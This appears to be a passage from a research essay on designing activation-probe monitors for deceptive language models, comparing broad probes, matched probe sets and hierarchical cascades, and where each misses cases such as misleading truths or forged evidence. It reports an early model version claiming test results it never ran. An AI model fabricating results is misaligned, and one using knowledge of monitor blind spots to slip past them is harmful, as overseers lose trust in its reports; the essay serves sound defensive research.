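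Labelled transcripts are easier to move between models, since any model can be run on them. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on sessions that other models had produced, by running the recorded text through their own model and collecting its activations. This works for harmful requests because the harm is in the text. It is less reliable for lies, because the same false statement can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Von Klinski and colleagues dealt with this by asking each model the same question five times in its ordinary assistant role, and dropping questions where its answers did not match the facts. A reference collection for deception would need a similar check for every new model. It would also need many examples of each kind of deception, because a single example can establish what a name refers to but is not enough for a probe to learn the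 category's boundary.

Monitors need revision when the model changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that developers train a probe once for each model, task and numerical precision. In its experiments on three open models, changing the precision or the number of texts processed together did not harm probes that read the prompt. Post-training can have a much larger effect, as it did on the refusal direction. Running the reference collection through each new version would show which changes matter.

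Some categories need revision even when the model stays the same. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding security flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so this category shrinks as those models improve. Anthropic's post gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have greatly helped attackers, but finding it today gives them no advantage because every scanner already detects it. A developer who revises such a category should run the old and new monitors on the same reference examples for a while. Otherwise, the developer cannot tell whether a fall in alarms reflects safer behaviour or a narrower definition.

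The last piece of advice is to prefer too few units to too many. *How to fail at species delimitation* concludes that, in most contexts, it is better to miss a real species than to recognise a false one. This is reasonable for a scientific classification, because a later study can still divide a species, and a false species may mislead other research until it is corrected.

Dividing deception into too few kinds can do more harm in a monitor than dividing it into too many. Using more kinds than the network does requires extra labelled examples and computing time and adds some false alarms, all of which the developer can measure. If a kind is left out, the monitor may miss it every time, and the logs won't show the misses. Suppose 20 of a million exchanges contain forged evidence and the broad probe catches none of them. A narrow probe that catches 15 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% adds about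 1,000 false alarms, or 67 for each forgery it catches. If someone can review an alarm in a few minutes and a forgery could do serious damage, the extra probe is worth having even if the network turns out not to represent forgery separately.

Conservationists sometimes have the same reason to split, since treating all giraffes as one species hides how few northern giraffes remain. The reversal therefore comes from how much harm each mistake does, not from any difference between animals and networks, and it also depends on what an alarm does. Where an alarm immediately blocks a user, weighting false alarms heavily, as Kramár and colleagues do, favours fewer detectors. The reversal is stronger where an alarm only triggers another check. It is strongest in testing, where a developer can divide deception into as many kinds as there are examples without disrupting any user.

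### A broad monitor, a matched set or both

A broad monitor takes less compute to run and may catch kinds of deception that nobody has listed. Von Klinski and colleagues' results are the best argument for it. They tested eight existing probes on three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with something that often accompanies it. One set was the square-bracket test described earlier. In another, preceding examples in the prompt made a false answer more likely than the true one. In the third, a character privately held a false belief, such as that 7 times 6 is 13. Every existing probe failed at least one test. Better training data let the researchers' own linear probe pass all three without dividing lies into kinds.

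A broad monitor also needs one threshold that works everywhere, but honest replies may score higher in some settings than in others. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this problem by asking the model a follow-up question and filling in its answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". Subtracting the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other removes any bias that the context adds equally to both. The extra question takes some computing time, so this method may suit a second check better than a monitor that scores every token.

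A broad monitor's good average performance can hide kinds of cases it misses. The best-supported detectors target false statements. If true but misleading statements score no higher than honest replies, no threshold will catch them without also flagging honest replies.

A matched set suits an organisation that knows which threats it wants to detect. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test set and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in those nine settings, and the generic probe's failures came largely from its training. These scores are an upper bound on what matching could achieve, because the probes trained on examples almost identical to the test cases and may have learned cues specific to each set.

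An organisation rarely has many examples of the exact deception it fears, particularly if no model has yet attempted it. A set of probes matched to specific kinds of deception also has no detector for a kind that nobody anticipated. Adding probes to cover more possibilities brings back the false-alarm problem, and the categories people choose may not match distinctions that the network represents.

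A hierarchy runs a broad, low-compute detector first and a more discriminating one after it. Anthropic's cybersecurity monitor works this way, and people have more practical experience with this design than with any other. The first stage can use a loose threshold because a false alarm only triggers a second check, and the second stage can use more compute because it processes little of the traffic.

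However, cases that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage catches 90% of cases and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5%. That figure treats the first stage's misses as random, but if the first stage systematically misses one kind of case, the whole system does too. This is a particular danger for deception, because the experiments with erased truth directions suggested that its types form overlapping groups rather than a tree. If a detector for false statements came first, misleading truths would never reach a detector built to catch them.

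Narrow probes for the kinds of cases that the broad probe is known to miss should therefore run beside it on all traffic. If the probes' errors were independent, a broad probe with a 1% false-alarm rate and three narrow probes at 0.1% each would raise about 13,000 false alarms per million, compared with 49,000 from ten probes at 0.5% each. A developer could choose the three narrow probes to cover the broad probe's weakest results in testing, and replace them when a new model has different gaps.

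The second check is harder. A classifier can read a flagged conversation and recognise a request for malware, but it may not be able to tell from the text whether a model believed a false statement. For this, Anthropic has tried a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary English. It used the tool in its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. A Claude-based investigator compared the descriptions with transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one coding session, an early version of the model told the user that a strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had not run any tests. From the activation at that point, the autoencoder described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

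This method does not fix the number of kinds in advance. Claude sorted the findings into groups afterwards, such as invented results and omitted caveats, and people reviewed the groups. But the descriptions come from another trained model, which can be wrong. In the coding session, the missing test runs were also visible in the transcript. A stronger test would use pairs of identical replies, one a lie and the other an honest mistake, and check whether the descriptions distinguish the two.
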